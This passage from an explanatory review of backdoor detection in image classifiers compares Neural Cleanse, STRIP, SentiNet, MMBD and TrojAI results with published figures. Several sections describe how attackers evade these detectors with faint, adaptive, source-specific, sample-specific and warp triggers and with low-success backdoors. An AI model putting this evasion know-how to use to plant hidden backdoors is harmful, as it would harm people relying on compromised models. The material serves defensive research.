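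The low poisoning rates explain part of this. UNICORN's developers reported a detection rate of 95% for patch backdoors when 5% of the training images were poisoned. Yang and colleagues measured 54% when 0.1% were poisoned.

### Clean classes that look backdoored

Even in a clean network, a small pattern can be enough to change the classification of many images to a particular class. For instance, black and white stripes might make the network classify many pictures of horses as "zebra", because stripes are a strong feature of real zebras. The search would then find a small pattern for that class, and the detector would raise a false alarm. In a backdoored network, such a class can also cause the detector to miss the real target, whose mask no longer stands out as unusually small.

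Such patterns, which Reese and colleagues call natural triggers, were one source of TrojAI's false alarms. Ex-Ray, one of the programme's methods for reducing these, compares the features a reconstructed trigger changes with those that already distinguish the two classes. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved Neural Cleanse's overall accuracy by 25%.

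Ex-Ray checks a trigger after the search has found it, whereas class subspace orthogonalization changes the search itself. Yang and colleagues, who proposed the method, observe that a perturbation can move images into a clean class only through that class's own features, but can move them into the target class through the trigger as well. If the search cannot use a class's own features, only the target class should remain easy to reach.

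Yang and colleagues first show this for a linear classifier, which scores class k by multiplying a feature vector y by a weight vector w_k. Among all vectors y of length 1, the highest possible score is the length of w_k. Suppose a clean class with strong features has a weight vector of length 10. The target class has a part of length 6 from its own features and a part of length 5 from the trigger, at right angles to each other. Its weight vector then has length

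√(6² + 5²) ≈ 7.8

so the clean class looks more suspicious than the target. Now require y to be at right angles to all the clean training images of the class being tested. The highest score drops to 0 for the clean class and 5 for the target class.

This example assumes that the weights of a clean class are a combination of its training images, and that the trigger contributes something those images lack. Deep networks do not meet these conditions exactly, so the method only discourages the use of class features:

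1. From a few clean images of class c, learn a mask over the network's features. The features it keeps should be enough to recognise the class, while the remaining ones should not.
2. During the search, compare the features of each altered image with the masked features of real images of class c. The comparison uses the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
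3. Add the average similarity, with negative values set to 0, to the detector's objective as a penalty.

The penalty is an extra term, so it can be added to many existing detectors. Yang and colleagues added it to Neural Cleanse, the class-pair search and MMBD. MMBD uses no clean images and searches for an input that maximises the gap between one class's raw score and the next highest. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 networks in which the trigger works on images from every class except the target.

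| Detector | Clean networks wrongly flagged | Patch detected | Blended pattern detected | Warp detected | Sample-specific pattern detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 28% | 90% | 82% | 26% | 44% |
| Neural Cleanse with the penalty | 30% | 100% | 100% | 54% | 74% |
| Class-pair search | 38% | 0% | 90% | 46% | 4% |
| Class-pair search with the penalty | 28% | 54% | 100% | 62% | 12% |
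| MMBD | 14% | 82% | 98% | 90% | 76% |
| MMBD with the penalty | 4% | 92% | 100% | 88% | 84% |

The penalty nearly always raised the detection rate, but it reduced false alarms less consistently. For Neural Cleanse, the false-alarm rate did not fall on CIFAR-10. On a 40-class set of photographs it fell from 90% to 72%, which is still far too high for practical use. Each figure is based on only ten clean networks, so small differences mean little. For example, MMBD's drop from 14% to 4% is a change from seven wrong flags to two in 50 runs.

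The class-pair search wrongly flagged 38% of clean networks here and none in the 2020 experiments. Miller and Kesidis worked on both studies, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the difference. The two studies used different network architectures and training procedures, so a false alarm rate measured on one set of networks may not apply to another.

An obvious way to attack the penalty is to make the trigger resemble the target class. Yang and colleagues tried this with pieces of a dog's face as the trigger and "dog" as the target class. MMBD with the penalty still detected at least 90% of these backdoors, even when the pieces were nearly opaque. It did worse on a stricter source-specific trigger, for which they trained networks to respond to a patch on images from one class and ignore it on images from the others. The detection rate fell from 96% to 70% for MMBD with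 the penalty, and from 94% to 48% for Neural Cleanse without it.

### Results from the TrojAI programme

TrojAI provides the broadest test of trigger reconstruction, because the evaluators built the networks and kept the test sets hidden from the contestants. Reese and colleagues report that it performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds and call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the networks grew larger.

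In the first four image classification rounds, the Purdue University team had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.92. Indiana University's team, which entered three of those rounds, had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.71, so the details of the search matter a great deal. The contestants also had networks already labelled as clean or backdoored, which most defenders lack. TopoTrigger, for example, favours compact patterns in its search and then passes the reconstructed triggers to a classifier trained on labelled networks. Its accuracy rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of these networks.

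The report's results table covers 17 rounds and includes language, reinforcement learning and malware detection as well as images. Some of its highest scores may not come from trigger reconstruction. Two reinforcement learning rounds have AUROCs of 1.00, but the method the report describes for them analyses how sensitive the network's outputs are to its inputs, without reconstructing a trigger.

Reese and colleagues say that reconstruction assumes a consistent trigger that is small in feature space. Searching features instead of pixels therefore relaxes the size requirement but does not remove it. They add that the search needs a lot of computing power and careful tuning, and that it can perform poorly when several triggers share a target class or when the trigger looks like ordinary data.

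A gradient search must also be able to reach the trigger. The Indiana team found that it often can because a backdoored network's output changes slowly around triggered images, so a pattern close to the trigger already has some effect. When they trained networks whose output changed more sharply there, the backdoor still worked but gradient-based reconstruction failed to find it. Researchers have also argued on theoretical grounds, including in a 2026 claim, that no efficient method, gradient-based or not, can detect certain backdoors, assuming that some computational problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time.

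## Triggers that do not survive the disturbance

Researchers measure attack success on undisturbed images, but STRIP tests the trigger on blended images. A trigger can work on every image an attacker sends but lose its effect when another image is blended over it, in which case STRIP passes the attacker's image as clean.

### How many blends the trigger must win

A simplified model shows how much disturbance a trigger has to withstand before STRIP can detect it. Suppose the trigger decides the prediction in a share s of the blends, and the network gives the target class all the probability in those blends, so their entropy is 0. In the other blends the trigger has no effect, and the entropy equals the clean mean μ. The score of the suspect image is then

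H = s·0 + (1 − s)·μ = (1 − s)·μ

STRIP flags the image if H is at or below the boundary b, so detection requires

s ≥ 1 − b/μ

For the small trigger on CIFAR-10, at a false rejection rate of 1%, the formula gives a required share of 1 − 0.28/0.97 ≈ 0.71. A trigger that determined the prediction in 60 of 100 blends would produce a score of 0.39 and pass. On the GTSRB network the required share is about 0.85, so a trigger could determine the prediction in 80 of 100 blends and pass. The table applies the formula to the means and boundaries that Gao and colleagues published.

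| Network and trigger | Share needed at 0.5% false rejection | At 1% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, heart | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| GTSRB, small | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

A defender who accepts more false alarms can catch weaker triggers. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean clean score, so the required share is roughly 2.33σ/μ. This share is high on GTSRB because clean scores there vary a lot relative to their mean.

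The calculation is only an illustration. A half-destroyed trigger may make the network split its prediction between the target class and the classes of the two pictures, giving a higher entropy than a clean blend. The trigger would then have to determine the prediction in more of the other blends for the test to detect it. The required share also varies by image. On CIFAR-10, it is only 0.53 for an image whose blends would average 0.6 bits without the trigger, but 0.80 for one whose blends would average 1.4 bits. Gao and colleagues report entropies rather than survival shares, except for three MNIST digits on which the trigger determined the prediction in all 1,000 blends, so their data can't confirm the model directly.

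A fainter overlay preserves more of the trigger, which raises s, but it also preserves more of a clean image. This lowers the clean mean and leaves less room below it for a boundary, so a defender can't solve the problem just by blending more lightly.

### Two results on faint triggers

Gao and colleagues tested faint triggers on CIFAR-10 by making the small trigger between 50% and 90% transparent and training a separate network for each setting. At 90% transparency the trigger was almost invisible but still succeeded on 99.93% of images. At a false rejection rate of 0.5%, STRIP missed 0.10% of the triggered images at this setting and none at the other four.

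Some images with the faintest trigger came close to looking clean. The highest score for a triggered image was 0.62 at 90% transparency and 0.017 at 80%. If the clean mean was near 0.97, as in the main experiment, a score of 0.62 under the simplified model means the trigger determined the prediction in only about 36% of the blends.

Xue and colleagues proposed the test that adds a universal perturbation. When they compared it with STRIP on what they call low-intensity triggers, STRIP did much worse.

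| Dataset | Trigger intensity | Caught by STRIP | Clean images STRIP wrongly flagged | Caught by the universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 63.40% | 32.60% | 99.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 96.32% | 10.43% | 99.76% |
| GTSRB | 0.2 | 73.95% | 11.20% | 99.91% |

They explain that blending destroys a faint trigger, so the image's entropy resembles a clean image's. This probably accounts for some of the misses, but faintness alone can't explain the gap between the two papers' results. If "intensity" means opacity, these triggers were 85%, 50% and 80% transparent, so all three were easier to see than the faintest one Gao and colleagues used.

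The experiments also used different networks and trigger patterns. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset on which both teams tested faint triggers, and the gap is smallest there. Gao and colleagues used an eight-layer network on it, while Xue and colleagues used a ResNet. On GTSRB, Xue and colleagues used AlexNet, an older architecture, whereas the original STRIP experiments used a ResNet and an opaque trigger. Triggers that failed even without blending explain few of STRIP's misses on GTSRB, because the trigger failed on only 2.11% of images and STRIP missed 26.05%.

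The false alarms suggest a problem with the reproduction of STRIP. Its boundary should fix the false rejection rate in advance, usually at about 1%, but this version flagged nearly a third of clean Fashion-MNIST images. Either Xue and colleagues set the boundary differently or the clean scores were far from a normal distribution. Lowering the boundary to reach 1% would have reduced the detection rates further, so the true gap on Fashion-MNIST is wider than 63.4% against 99.6%. But STRIP is poorly suited to a network that makes confident predictions on so many blends of clean images, whatever the trigger looks like.

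Both results can be right, because networks may differ in how strongly they learn to respond to a faint pattern. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the response was strong enough to survive blending. Running one STRIP implementation on both sets of networks, and counting how many blends are classified as the target class, would show how much of the difference in results comes from the trigger.

The universal perturbation also missed more triggered images on CIFAR-10 when the trigger was fainter. Xue and colleagues report that it missed 0.30% at 50% transparency and 3.70% at 80%. STRIP missed none at 80% in its inventors' experiments, so the ranking of the two methods depends on whose figures one uses. On Fashion-MNIST, the perturbation's miss rate showed no clear trend, at 4.60% for 60% transparency and 0.63% for 80%.

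### A network trained to be unsure about blends

An attacker who controls training can also make a strong trigger fail only when another image is blended over it. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a CIFAR-10 network to give uncertain predictions on blends containing the trigger. The backdoor still worked on 99.95% of unblended triggered images, and the network classified 86.61% of clean images correctly. Triggered and clean images had similar entropies, so STRIP could no longer tell them apart.

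On this network, the entropy scores of clean images were always above 3.0, close to the ten-class maximum of 3.32, whereas they averaged 1.11 on the ordinary network with the same trigger. A prediction with an entropy of 3.0 assigns at most about 35% of the probability to its most likely class. The network had evidently learned to make uncertain predictions on blends in general. The clean scores also no longer followed a normal distribution, and Gao and colleagues saw the same abnormal pattern on GTSRB. They conclude that a defender can detect this attack from the entropies of clean images alone.

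That check works when the entropies are as extreme as these. In less extreme cases, the defender needs to know what value is normal, and the clean means in the original experiments ranged from 0.19 to 1.11. Gao and colleagues say an advantage of STRIP is that it needs no other networks for comparison, but deciding that a clean mean is too high may well require some. Innocent training choices can also change the entropy of blends. One example is mixup, a common technique that trains a network on blended images with labels mixed in the same proportions.

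The attacker also doesn't need to raise the entropies anywhere near 3.0. A triggered image passes once its entropy exceeds the boundary, which was 0.38 on the ordinary network with this trigger. The one attack that Gao and colleagues tried far exceeded this boundary, so its failure is weak evidence that an attack with a smaller overshoot would also fail.

*Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025), which presents a backdoor that its creator can later remove, offers some evidence that the check does not always work. In tests on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the backdoored networks produced STRIP entropies similar to those of clean networks. The paper shows this in plots, without error rates, so readers cannot tell how many triggered images STRIP would have missed.

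### Triggers that do not override the image

STRIP relies on a trigger that overrides whatever else the image shows. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed "adaptive" triggers whose effect also depends on the rest of the image, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. They mainly wanted to evade detectors that look for separate groups of activations, but they also tested STRIP on CIFAR-10, both for cleaning the training set and for checking images sent to the trained network.

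| Trigger | Attack success | Caught in the training set | Caught at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive patch | 97.5% | 21.3% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary blended picture | 89.0% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| Adaptively blended picture | 76.5% | 0.7% | 7.4% |

STRIP wrongly flagged about 10% of clean images in every case. It did worse than chance on the adaptively blended picture, because flagging 10% of all images at random would catch 10% of the triggered ones. The adaptive patch was hard to find in the training set but easy to find at test time, because the training images carried a weaker version of it.

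STRIP missed most of the ordinary blended images (third row). At test time, 89.0% of them reached the target class and STRIP caught 14.3%, so at least 74.7% succeeded without being flagged. For the adaptive version, between 69.1% and 76.5% did. The adaptive design therefore gave the attacker little or no advantage against STRIP at test time and helped mainly in the training set.

The ordinary blended picture was Hello Kitty, the same cartoon on which STRIP made no errors when its inventors, Gao and colleagues, tested it. They used 30% opacity, whereas Qi and colleagues used 20% and only 150 poisoned training images. The networks and the STRIP implementations also differed, so opacity may not be the main cause of the different results. Still, the comparison shows that a trigger's general appearance does not reliably predict whether STRIP will catch it.

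Qi and colleagues then varied the adaptive patch at test time while keeping STRIP's false rejection rate at 10%. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the possible range for the share of triggered images that both fooled the network and passed the check.

| Patch used at test time | Attack success | Caught by STRIP | Succeeded and passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 97.5% | 99.0% | 0–1.0% |
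| Second | 86.5% | 70.0% | 16.5–30.0% |
| Third | 59.7% | 35.0% | 24.7–59.7% |
| Weakest | 25.6% | 5.3% | 20.3–25.6% |

Lowering the detection rate also lowers the attack's success rate, and past some point this is no longer worthwhile for the attacker. The weakest patch almost completely escaped STRIP, but its success rate could not have been much higher than the third patch's and may have been far lower.

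Neural Cleanse did no better against blended pictures. After Qi and colleagues used it to search for a trigger and retrain the network, the ordinary blended trigger still worked on 87.5% of images and the adaptive one on 72.4%. The two patch triggers' success rates fell to 1.7% and 2.2%.

### Weak triggers in combination

In the adaptive attacks, making the trigger harder to detect reduced its success. Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *A4O*, tried to avoid this trade-off by combining several weak triggers. They first confirmed it for three single triggers, a warp, a blended pattern and a sharpening filter. Attack success fell as each trigger became weaker, even though they trained a new network for each strength.

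One combined trigger applied a slight warp, faint noise and mild sharpening to the same image. It succeeded on 99.96% of CIFAR-10 images, 99.77% of CelebA images and all images from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Each component alone succeeded on only about 20–40% of images. A trigger that almost always works on undisturbed images may therefore fail when something disturbs part of it.

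The entropies of clean and triggered images looked similar under STRIP, though the evidence is again a set of plots without error rates. In the simplified model, if only one component still worked after blending and it activated the backdoor in 30% of the blends, a triggered CIFAR-10 image would score about 0.7 × 0.97 = 0.68, far above the boundary of 0.28. This could explain the similarity, but it is a guess because Vu and colleagues did not measure which components survive blending.

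Neural Cleanse also failed to flag the networks on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, where the anomaly index stayed below the cutoff of 2. The mask and pattern that Neural Cleanse uses to describe a trigger can't represent warping or sharpening. Vu and colleagues left Tiny-ImageNet out of this test because even a clean network exceeded the cutoff on that dataset.

The paper's own results contradict its conclusion that the attack passes "all the known defense methods". The experiments included two defences based on BTI-DBF, which reconstructs triggers from the network's features, and each cut the combined trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 to below 2%. One also reduced accuracy on clean images from 94.72% to 79.35%, but the other kept it at 90.89%. A variant that generated its warp with a second network was more resistant, with success rates of 6.41% and 67.52% after the two defences. The combined trigger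 lacks the properties that STRIP and Neural Cleanse need, but it still has others that different methods can use.

### Backdoors that usually fail

In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) studied backdoors with a low attack success rate (ASR), which fail on most triggered images even without a disturbance. They took networks with ordinary, strong backdoors and weakened the response to the trigger until only a small share of triggered images were classified as the target class. Accuracy on clean images stayed nearly the same.

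For both patches and blended patterns, STRIP and Neural Cleanse detected the original backdoors but classified the weakened versions as clean. Under STRIP, the entropies of images with weakened triggers overlapped substantially with those of clean images. The weakened triggers quickly stopped working as the disturbance grew stronger, while the original ones kept working. Neural Cleanse no longer found an unusually small mask for the target class, because its search relies on a pattern that works on nearly every image.

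Most of the evidence on these two methods is plots and verdicts. Riaz and Yu give more detail for DeBackdoor, which searches for a trigger and scores how strongly the best one it finds pushes images towards a class. A score near 1 indicates a backdoor.

| Dataset | Clean network | Original backdoor | Weakened backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
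| GTSRB | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

The weakened networks scored slightly higher than the clean ones on all three datasets. A lower threshold might catch them, but choosing one would require knowing how much the scores of clean networks vary, and one clean network per dataset can't show that.

These misses matter only on the few images where the trigger works, so the most useful test of STRIP would measure its error rate on those images alone.

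Riaz and Yu argue that a low success rate is only a minor problem for the attacker, who supplies the network, keeps a copy and can test images on it in advance. The defender sees only the images the attacker then chooses to send. If the trigger worked on 5% of images, for example, the chance of at least one success among 50 candidates would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

This argument holds only for attackers who have a copy of the victim's network and control the exact image it receives. Someone who only slips poisoned images into a dataset has no copy to test against, and a copy becomes less reliable if the victim retrains the network. A person who uploads a file to a website controls the exact image, but someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign does not. If the trigger worked in one view out of twenty, the network would classify the sign correctly in the other nineteen.

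An attacker who has a copy of the network and can edit the image file can compute an ordinary adversarial perturbation without a backdoor. Gao and colleagues make the same point about attackers who only want to change the prediction for particular inputs. The weakened backdoor is therefore worth planting only if it makes the perturbation easier to compute. Riaz and Yu report that triggered images needed substantially fewer optimisation steps to reach the target class on the weakened networks than on clean ones. This saves the attacker computation, but the original backdoor, which a Post-it note could trigger, offered a much larger advantage.

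## Triggers that depend on the image

A source-specific trigger works only on images from certain classes, and a sample-specific trigger has a different pattern on each image. A warping trigger shifts the image's own pixels, so the change it makes depends on what the image shows. Such triggers can defeat STRIP and SentiNet because these methods combine the trigger with content from other images, and can defeat Neural Cleanse because it looks for one pattern that works on every image.

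### Patches that work only on certain classes

Ordinary backdoors tend to spread beyond the classes the attacker used to plant them. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained traffic-sign networks using poisoned images from a single class. The networks still classified 54.6% of images with the trigger patch, taken from all classes, as the target class. They did the same for 98.7% of random images that had the patch but belonged to no class. To keep the backdoor within one class, the attacker must also train the network to ignore the patch on images from other classes. After such training, the patch succeeded on 98.0% of images from the source class and 4.7% of images from other classes.

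The backdoor in a network like this activates only when the image contains both the patch and the features of the source class. Blending weakens those features and adds features from another class, so the trigger can fail even if the patch remains clearly visible.

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on a CIFAR-10 network with seven source classes, from "airplane" to "frog", and "horse" as the target. The patch made the network classify 98.20% of images from the source classes as horses, but only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropy distributions of clean and triggered images looked different, but a defender would need triggered images to use that difference. STRIP sets its boundary from clean images alone, and many triggered images can stay above it even when the distributions visibly differ. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against source-specific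 triggers under their own assumptions, but they gave no error rates.

Seven source classes out of ten is also a fairly easy case for STRIP. Suppose the trigger survives a blend only if the overlaid image comes from a source class or the target class. With overlays drawn evenly from all ten classes, it would survive in 80% of blends. Under the simplified model used earlier for faint triggers, STRIP needs the trigger to survive in about 71% of blends on CIFAR-10, so it could still detect the image. With one source class, the trigger would survive in only 20% of blends, or about 5% on a 43-class traffic-sign network.

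Tang and colleagues tested backdoors restricted in this way, using a single source class for the traffic signs. They set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of triggers and measured false alarms. The false-alarm percentages refer to clean images, except for Neural Cleanse, where they refer to clean classes.

| Detector | GTSRB, ordinary trigger | GTSRB, source-specific | CIFAR-10, ordinary trigger | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
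|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.36% | 92.5% |

Random guessing would give a false alarm rate of 95% here, so Neural Cleanse was no better than guessing on the traffic signs. STRIP could still detect the trigger to some extent on CIFAR-10, but its false alarm rate there rose from 21.6% to 71.8% when it had to catch 99% of triggered images instead of 95%.

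Tang and colleagues also gave STRIP an advantage by taking the overlays only from the source class. At the 95% detection rate, false alarms fell to 54.2% on the traffic signs and 11.3% on CIFAR-10. The team attributes the remaining errors to blending, which damages the features of the source class even when both images belong to it. On CIFAR-10, clean images of the source class probably also cause false alarms, because blending them only with other images of that class should leave their predictions unchanged and make them look triggered. If a tenth of the clean images belonged to that class, they alone could account for most of the 11.3%.

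A real defender would not know which class to use, because the network's prediction for a triggered image shows the target class but not the source class. The defender would have to repeat the test with overlays from every class, and each repetition would add false alarms.

Tang and colleagues tested SentiNet's paste step on its own by giving the detector the exact location of the trigger instead of using heatmaps to find it. When they pasted the patch onto other images, it rarely changed the prediction, much like a harmless region cut from a clean image. Better heatmaps would therefore not solve the problem.

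Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes the network assign nearly all images to a given class. If the backdoor works on only one source class out of 43, it helps with only about 2% of the images. The pattern has to change the network's output on the rest without using the backdoor, so the target class ends up with a mask about as large as any other class's. At the usual cutoff of 2, Neural Cleanse flagged the target class in 89 of 1,376 traffic-sign networks (6.5%), compared with 5.4% of the other classes.

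Tang and colleagues had a reason to show older detectors failing, because they were proposing their own, but they used the original code for STRIP and Neural Cleanse, and both did far better on ordinary triggers. Their detector, SCAn, looks for a class whose activations form two groups, using the normal variation within the other classes as a guide. At the same 95% detection rate, it wrongly flagged 0.32% of clean traffic signs. It needs about 50 triggered images to be reliable, so it would probably miss the first few attacks on a deployed network.

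### A new pattern for each image

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ISSBA trigger, which uses a neural network to hide the same short text in each image as noise that depends on the image. *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe* (2022) describes such triggers by replacing the fixed pattern μ with a generator's output, μ = g(x).

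ISSBA succeeded on 99.5% of images from 200 ImageNet classes and on every image in a set of celebrity faces. It also worked on nearly all images made of random pixels, as long as each received its own trigger noise. The trigger therefore works on almost any image, even though its pattern differs from image to image.

Blending a triggered image with a clean image z gives

b = α·(x + n(x)) + β·z = α·x + β·z + α·n(x)

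where n(x) is the noise made for x. The blend weakens the noise if α is below 1. It also leaves that noise on a different picture, for which the generator would have produced different noise.

Li and colleagues took the trigger noise made for one image and added it to another. The attack then succeeded on only 23.3% of ImageNet images, but still on 98.1% of faces. They suggest that the faces are similar enough for the noise to transfer. A trigger described as "sample-specific" may therefore vary between images and still work on images it wasn't made for. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* uses a cross-trigger test to ensure that patterns cannot be reused this way.

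Under STRIP, images with ISSBA triggers had higher entropies than images with patches, on both ImageNet and the face dataset. Noise made for one face image also worked on others, so the fact that mixing weakens the noise probably mattered more there. Li and colleagues plot the entropies but don't give error rates. They also describe STRIP's score as the entropy of the average prediction, which differs from the published formula.

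The ISSBA paper tested only the heatmap step of SentiNet. The heatmaps found the patches but not the ISSBA noise, so SentiNet would have no correct region to cut out. Even with the correct region, the paste test would put noise made for one image onto others, and noise moved this way worked poorly as a trigger on ImageNet.

With an 18-layer ResNet, Neural Cleanse gave ISSBA a lower anomaly index than the patches on both datasets, and its reconstructed patterns looked meaningless. But with VGG-16, ISSBA had the highest anomaly index of the three attacks on the face dataset. Li and colleagues still count this as a failure of Neural Cleanse because the reconstructed pattern did not resemble the trigger. That standard is too strict if the defender only wants to know whether the network has a backdoor, since a different pattern can reveal the same shortcut.

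The borrowed noise may explain this exception. If noise from one face works on 98.1% of others, a single pattern comes close to the 99% success rate Neural Cleanse requires. But the noise covers the whole image, so Neural Cleanse would still need to find a compact pattern with the same effect. The borrowed-noise test used the ResNet, so this explanation is a guess for VGG-16.

Yang and colleagues, who did not design ISSBA, later found that Neural Cleanse missed more than half of their CIFAR-10 networks with a sample-specific trigger. This fits Abbasi and colleagues' conclusion that methods for reconstructing triggers work on reusable patches but struggle with patterns that vary by image.

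### Warps of the image itself

WaNet, introduced by Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the image slightly, as if someone had printed it on rubber and stretched it unevenly. If M(p) is the shift at position p, the new image is

x′(p) = x(p + M(p))

The shifts are the same for every image, but the pixel changes they cause depend on the image. A shift changes nothing in a patch of plain sky, while at the edge of a road sign it can replace a white pixel with a red one.

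The warp succeeded on 98.8% to 99.9% of images across four datasets. It was also hard to see. Forty people who had been told about the attack misjudged 28% of a mixed set of clean and warped traffic signs, compared with at most 7.7% for four other attacks.

Blending a warped image with an ordinary one gives

b(p) = α·x(p + M(p)) + β·z(p)

When STRIP blends a triggered image with another image z, only the triggered image is warped. Warping z in the same way would produce a properly warped blend, but the defender would need to know the warp M. Nguyen and Tran explain that STRIP's overlays break the warp, and their plots show similar entropies for clean and backdoored networks.

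SentiNet has no natural region to cut out because the warp covers the whole image. The heatmaps for warped images looked like those from a clean network. Pasting part of a warped image onto another image would leave only the pasted part warped.

Neural Cleanse caught an early version of the attack. The network had learned small pixel-level traces left by the warping process instead of the warp itself. A few scattered points could imitate those traces, so the pattern Neural Cleanse reconstructed was unusually small. Nguyen and Tran then trained the network to classify images with other warps correctly, which forced it to learn the attacker's specific warp. The anomaly index fell below 2 on all four datasets.

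Two networks can therefore respond to the same warp for different reasons, and a detector may catch only one of them. This may help explain why results for STRIP on warps vary so much. Nguyen and Tran claimed that no existing algorithm could recognise their backdoor, but in later tests by Yang and colleagues, MMBD detected most CIFAR-10 networks with a warp trigger.

### STRIP on seven triggers

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) compared STRIP with other detectors in *SCALE-UP*, the paper that proposed their own. They ran STRIP's official code on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet networks in which each of the first six triggers below succeeded on at least about 98% of images. The results are AUROCs.

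| Trigger | Property it lacks | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | None | 0.989 | 0.959 |
| Patch added only to training images of the target class (Label-Consistent) | None that STRIP needs | 0.941 | 0.939 |
| Patch that tolerates changes in position and appearance (PhysicalBA) | Fixed position and appearance | 0.971 | 0.959 |
| Universal adversarial perturbation (TUAP) | Small and local | 0.671 | 0.638 |
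| Warp (WaNet) | Small and local, same pattern on every image | 0.475 | 0.501 |
| Sample-specific noise (ISSBA) | Small and local, same pattern on every image | 0.498 | 0.471 |
| Source-specific patch | Works on any image | 0.617 | 0.601 |

PhysicalBA imitates photographs of a sticker, whose position and lighting may vary from one photo to the next. Training on these variations makes the trigger more robust, which also helps STRIP detect it, because a robust trigger is more likely to keep working after STRIP blends the image with another.

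TUAP's trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a pattern that already pushes images towards the target class on a clean network. Backdoor training strengthens this effect. The low AUROC on TUAP probably arises because blending weakens a pattern made of many small changes. Variation between images cannot explain it, because the trigger is the same on every image.

Another test in the same paper supports this explanation. It adds increasing amounts of random noise to the suspect image instead of overlaying another picture. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.939 for the patch, 0.698 for TUAP, 0.497 for the warp and 0.421 for ISSBA. These results are close to STRIP's, although the test adds no content from other images. The warp and ISSBA may therefore fail in a blend mainly because the overlay disturbs fine detail.

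The source-specific patch fails for a different reason, which is that the backdoor needs a recognisable object from the source class as well as the patch. Three detectors that alter the suspect image without adding another picture, including SCALE-UP, had AUROCs of at least 0.949 on this trigger with CIFAR-10. The object remains recognisable in those tests, so both the object and the patch are still present.

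The SCALE-UP team had an interest in showing that older methods fail, and one member, Yiming Li, also worked on ISSBA. But their results are not the only evidence that STRIP is weak against warps and sample-specific noise. STRIP also did worse than guessing on warps in the 2026 tests by Lin and colleagues. It did somewhat better on ISSBA in those tests, so the score of 0.498 may not apply to every network.

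### Adding a universal perturbation to these triggers

Xue and colleagues tested their universal-perturbation detector on small fixed patterns, so any claim about how it would handle triggers that depend on the image is a prediction.

The perturbation would probably stop many source-specific triggers from working. It is chosen to make the network misclassify clean images, so it should damage the features of the source class along with those of other classes. The network would then no longer recognize the object that the patch depends on, so its prediction would change and the detector would treat the image as clean.

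Warps and ISSBA noise may also be too fragile. The root-mean-square change in pixel values, on the 0–255 scale, is about 11 for ISSBA noise on ImageNet, calculated from the signal-to-noise ratio that Li and colleagues report, and about 14 for the perturbation Xue and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The datasets differ, but a perturbation roughly as strong as the trigger could easily hide it.

However, if the perturbation itself moved nearly every image to the target class, as it may have done in the published tests, the detector would also catch warps and source-specific patches, whether or not the trigger survived. Testing the detector on these triggers would help show which explanation of its published results is correct. A high detection rate on warps, with most false alarms in the target class, would suggest that the perturbation itself was moving images to that class.

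### What the attacker gives up

To use ISSBA, the attacker needs the program that generates the noise, which takes about 0.2 seconds per image, and must be able to edit each image before the network receives it. A sticker on a road sign would not work, because it cannot produce new noise for each frame a passing car records.

A warp has a similar limitation, although it can still work after the warped image is photographed. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, and the backdoor worked on 96% of the photographs. But the attacker still had to warp each image before displaying it. To warp a whole street scene in the same way, an attacker would have to tamper with the camera or its software.

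Abbasi and colleagues report that physical objects such as sunglasses and stickers can be highly effective triggers but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

These complex triggers can also leave other signs of a backdoor. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which ISSBA and WaNet made CIFAR-10 networks unusually sensitive to noisy or unfamiliar images. They trained some of their own networks differently to avoid this sensitivity, so an attacker may be able to do the same.

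A source-specific patch takes less work to use, because it can still be a sticker or a pair of glasses and needs no computation at the time of the attack. But the attacker needs more influence over the training data, because the network must also learn when to ignore the patch. Gao and colleagues point out that this is harder in federated learning, where many participants train a network together and an attacker may not control the other participants' classes.

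The argument that an attacker could use an ordinary adversarial perturbation instead of a backdoor is stronger against ISSBA, which already requires editing every image, than against a source-specific patch. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a face-recognition network mistakes a dishonest system administrator for the chief executive. The administrator needs a trigger that works on one face in any photograph, and gains nothing if it also works on other people.

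## Testing consistency without mixing images

STRIP has trouble with warping triggers and source-specific patches partly because it overlays other images on the suspect image. Several later detectors perturb the image or the network without adding outside content.

### Multiplying the pixels

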